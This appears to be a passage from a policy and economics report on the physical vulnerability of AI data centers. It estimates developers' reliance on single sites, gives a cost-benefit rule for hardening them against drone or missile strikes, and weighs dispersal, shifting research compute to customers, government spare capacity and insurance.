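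Individual companies depend much more heavily on single sites. The table compares each developer's capacity at the end of 2025 with that of its largest known sites.

| Developer | Capacity used (H100 equivalents) | Largest known site or sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 600,000–700,000 | Colossus 1 and 2, both in Memphis: 550,000 | 80–90% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | New Carlisle, Indiana: 470,000 | About 40% |
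| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Stargate Abilene, Texas: 250,000 | About 14% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google's New Albany site, Ohio: 210,000 | At most 13% |

The capacity figures for the last three developers come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the New Carlisle figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). They are estimates with wide margins of error. Anthropic's total could be from 0.84 to 1.72 million, which would put the Indiana campus's share between 27 and 56 percent. OpenAI may also have had up to a fifth of its capacity at the Atlanta site it shares with Microsoft.

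The companies have since become more dependent on the same places. Renting space in Memphis made Anthropic less reliant on Indiana, but a disaster in Memphis would now hurt two leading developers at once.

The largest sites are growing about as fast as the industry. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or slightly more than tripled each year. The world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025. The biggest site's share of the world total has therefore changed little, although its price has risen by tens of billions of dollars.

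A large site may contain several targets. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are within about 10 kilometers of each other. A fire would rarely spread that far, but a long series of strikes could reach every building.

### A rule for when hardening pays

An owner can compare the price of hardening with the loss it prevents on average. Hardening pays if

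cost of hardening < p × e × (V + D × T)

where p is the chance of losing the site during its working life, e is the fraction of that chance that hardening removes, V is the value of the site, D is what the owner loses in each month without it, and T is the replacement time in months. The part in parentheses is the full price of a loss: the owner has to pay for a new site and do without one in the meantime.

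Suppose V is $30 billion, D is $1 billion, p is 5 percent and e is 40 percent, and hardening costs $0.9 billion. These round numbers are illustrative, but some are based on real sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts the cost of Stargate Abilene at $31.2 billion and that of New Carlisle at $39.3 billion. Anthropic's rent in Memphis is as much as $1.25 billion a month. The chance of loss is a guess, since nobody has destroyed an AI campus of this size.

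In this example, hardening lowers the chance of losing the site from 5 percent to 3 percent, so it is worth 2 percent of the cost of a loss.

- If replacement takes 6 months, a loss costs $30 billion + $6 billion = $36 billion. Hardening saves $0.72 billion on average, less than its price.
- If replacement takes 24 months, a loss costs $54 billion. Hardening saves $1.08 billion, and it pays.
- The two sides are equal when a loss costs $45 billion, which corresponds to a replacement time of 15 months.

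SpaceXAI took about 15 months to build the first 946 megawatts of Colossus 2, almost exactly the rebuild time at which hardening breaks even. But a quarter of that capacity was running after 8 months and half after 13, so an owner who rebuilt on the same schedule would lose the equivalent of about 13 months of full use. Hardening would save that owner $0.86 billion, slightly less than it costs. Hardening therefore roughly breaks even for an American company that can rebuild as fast as SpaceXAI, and saves much more than it costs for one whose project stalls for lack of power.

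A full duplicate does far worse. An identical idle site spares the owner the wait for a replacement, but it doesn't protect the first site from destruction. With a replacement time of 24 months, the duplicate saves at most 5 percent of $24 billion, or $1.2 billion, and costs $30 billion. Keeping it instead of rebuilding would save another $1.5 billion on average, for a total still below a tenth of the price.

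### Changing the numbers

| Change to the example | Savings if replacement takes 6 months | Savings if it takes 24 months | Replacement time at which hardening breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.72 billion | $1.08 billion | 15 months |
| Chance of loss is 2% | $0.29 billion | $0.43 billion | 83 months |
| Chance of loss is 10% | $1.44 billion | $2.16 billion | Pays at any replacement time |
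| Hardening removes 20% of the chance | $0.36 billion | $0.54 billion | 60 months |
| Loss of use is $0.5 billion a month | $0.66 billion | $0.84 billion | 30 months |
| Loss of use is $2 billion a month | $0.84 billion | $1.56 billion | 7.5 months |

The chance of loss affects the savings more than the replacement time does. Quadrupling the replacement time raises the savings by half, while doubling the chance of loss doubles them. A replacement time of 60 or 83 months is longer than most accelerators stay competitive, so hardening wouldn't pay in those two rows. Scarce chips can justify a wall when the decision is close, but not where an attack is very unlikely.

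The fraction e depends on the mix of threats. If drones and missiles each account for half the danger, and a barrier stops 80 percent of the drone danger but none of the missile danger, e is 40 percent. It is lower if attackers can choose another target. If a quarter of the danger that hardening removes moves to an equally valuable site owned by the same company, e is effectively 30 percent. At 24 months the savings then drop to $0.81 billion, and hardening no longer pays for itself.

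Only a greater danger or a longer wait justifies more expensive construction. Putting a gigawatt site underground would cost an estimated $3 billion to $4 billion, about three to four times what the example can justify with a 24-month wait. But burial might remove much more than 40 percent of the chance of loss. The earlier break-even estimate for burial, an 8 to 11 percent chance of total loss, left out downtime. Adding two years of lost use at $1 billion a month to the loss of a $38 billion site lowers that estimate to roughly 5 to 6 percent.

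The rule also uses only average losses. It treats a 5 percent chance of losing $54 billion as equal to a certain loss of $2.7 billion, but losing $54 billion could bankrupt a company that would easily survive losing $2.7 billion. Such a company has reason to pay more for protection than the rule would justify. A government may also want to pay more if hospitals or the armed forces depend on the site, because the owner's accounts don't include those users' losses.

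A cloud company that hardens a data center may not get all the benefit, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies. Suppose the cloud company bears the loss of the site and the developer bears the loss of use. At 24 months, hardening saves the cloud company $0.6 billion and the developer $0.48 billion. Neither would spend $0.9 billion alone, although together they would gain. They could share the cost through the rental contract, as subscribers to a transformer pool share the cost of its spares.

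### When nobody will sell a replacement

If the owner can't buy chips at any price, V drops out of the rule because the owner won't be paying for a new site, and T becomes the number of months the lost machines would still have worked. If that is 60 months, the loss is $60 billion and hardening saves $1.2 billion, which is more than it costs. With 30 months left, the saving falls to $0.6 billion and no longer covers the cost. The value of irreplaceable machines is therefore limited by their remaining working life, but an owner who can't get newer ones will keep old ones for longer. Yandex's A100 supercomputers had been in the rankings for nearly five years when the drones came, and the company still moved them.

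When chips are irreplaceable, the owner cannot buy spare capacity. It can still harden its sites, disperse the accelerators it has, and plan how to use whatever survives.

Hardening now needs to protect only the chips. Epoch AI estimates that servers and network equipment account for $26 billion of the $38 billion cost of a gigawatt site. The rest is land, building and utility works, which a sanctioned country can mostly supply itself.

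Dispersal limits what a single strike can destroy but, as Hausken and Levitin found, doesn't lower the average loss of equipment. It can still lower the average loss of useful work, because a company can move its most important work to the surviving chips. Suppose a company has five equal sites, each with an independent 5 percent chance of destruction. Half of its chips do critical work, and each of those is worth three times as much as a chip doing research. If the company loses one site, it can keep all the critical work running by cutting research, so it loses 10 percent of the value of its work instead of 20. Its expected loss is about 2.5 percent of that value. With all its chips at a single site facing the same risk, the expected loss would be 5 percent, because a strike that destroyed the site would stop the critical work along with the research.

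The gain disappears if one enemy destroys all five sites, and it shrinks if the company needs all the machines in one place for training.

### Letting urgent work displace research

AI companies already have something close to spare capacity, because much of their computing isn't urgent. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve users. Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training.

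Suppose a company runs five equal sites at full capacity, using half the capacity for customers and half for research. If it loses one site, it can still serve every customer with the remaining 80 percent by cutting research by 40 percent. If it loses two, it can still serve everyone, but only a fifth of its original research capacity is left. If it loses three, it has to turn customers away.

The company has to set up the procedure before it loses a site, with managers labeling each job by how long it can wait. When a site goes down, the least urgent jobs at the surviving sites save a checkpoint and stop. Engineers then load the customer-facing model from a copy already stored there and redirect users to it. This costs almost nothing compared with a duplicate site, but a company that has never practiced it may find that the research cluster can't accept users' requests or that nobody has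 the authority to stop an important experiment.

Some companies have much less room to do this than others. Going by the end-2025 figures, Anthropic could have lost its Indiana campus and, at least on paper, still had enough capacity for its users. SpaceXAI would have had 10 to 20 percent of its machines left after losing both Memphis sites.

Other obstacles are technical or contractual. Anthropic uses chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon, so it must be able to serve its model on whichever kind survives. Epoch AI also notes that cloud companies sell access to developers' models on computers that the developers may not control and so may be unable to reassign.

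A company that stops experiments for two years may also fall too far behind its competitors to catch up. If it can still buy chips, new ones can soon make up for a loss. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a company that lost a fifth of its machines would be back to its old total in about two months if its new sites opened on schedule, though it would still have less than it had planned. A company under sanctions can't rely on such growth, so any machine it moves from research to customers may be lost to research for good.

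This procedure also weakens the case for hardening. If displaced research is worth half as much as displaced customer service, the monthly loss of use drops from $1 billion to $0.5 billion, and the break-even replacement time doubles from 15 months to 30. An owner should therefore work out which work it can postpone before deciding how much to spend on hardening.

### Where to put the next billion

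The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, wants the federal government to designate AI data centers as a critical infrastructure sector and set minimum standards for their physical and cyber security. It estimates that existing gaps require an additional $2 billion in defenses by 2030, alongside at least $500 billion in computing. At the price in the example, $2 billion would harden two sites, so either the standards would be modest or the estimate is much too low. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI argues for acting early because companies could end up with dozens of sites that they can't retrofit to the necessary level of security.

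Brookings warns that reinforced buildings, underground halls, jamming and air defense are costly and may not protect reliably against sustained swarms of cheap drones or the loss of outside power. If so, e is small, and at 20 percent even a five-year wait only just justifies the expense. But a site can lose power without losing its chips, so owners of scarce accelerators should judge hardening by how many machines it saves, not by whether the service stays up.

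Supporters of dispersal can point to the concentration figures, and Brookings is also concerned about clusters that are "costly and slow to reconstitute" gathering in a few places abroad. But dispersal would require companies to give up the savings and the single training cluster that attract them to a giant site. The record size of a site keeps doubling, which suggests that few owners think the danger justifies giving these up. That judgment may be sound for a site in Indiana but not for one in the Gulf.

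The American Security Project also argues for spare computing capacity. It describes a fully fault-tolerant design as one that duplicates everything, including the AI hardware. It recommends faster permits and more power plants so that companies can build more data centers. Cloud providers that serve federal agencies already have to maintain backup capacity suited to the risk, but the requirement doesn't cover commercial AI sites.

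Building more data centers doesn't by itself create spare capacity, however, because companies will sell whatever they build as long as customers are bidding up the price of GPU time. A government that wants machines to stand idle would have to pay for them, and its orders would make other buyers wait longer. Utilities raised the same concern about delays when they objected to a federal stock of transformers.

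Paying for the right to interrupt other work would be much cheaper. If the government gave research users 5 percent of the rent on a $1-billion-a-month site in return for handing it over in an emergency, that would cost $0.6 billion a year, or $3 billion over five years, a tenth of the price of a duplicate. Russia has ordered something similar without paying for it in advance. But the research users need the machines for their own work. In a two-year emergency they would lose two years of that work for a small fraction of its value, and few would sign such a contract without a time limit.

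Congress could also shorten the wait for favored projects. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders ahead of others, and H.R. 5927, a bill that the American Security Project supports, would extend the act to designated AI infrastructure. This would help after the loss of one campus, but if several were lost, the government would mostly be choosing which owners wait.

Rebuilding with insurance suits owners who can get new chips within months. They avoid paying for walls that will probably never be tested, and the new site will have better accelerators than the old one. In the 24-month example, a policy covering both the site and the lost use would have to cost at least $2.7 billion over the site's life to match the insurer's average payout. Hardening would lower that minimum to $1.62 billion. If the insurer passed on the difference, the owner's discount would be larger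 than the $0.9 billion cost of hardening, so insurance can be a reason to harden a site as well as an alternative to hardening it.

War insurance costs extra, and its price in the Gulf jumped once the fighting began. It also pays in money rather than replacement chips, so a Russian company whose claim was paid in full would still have nobody to buy accelerators from.
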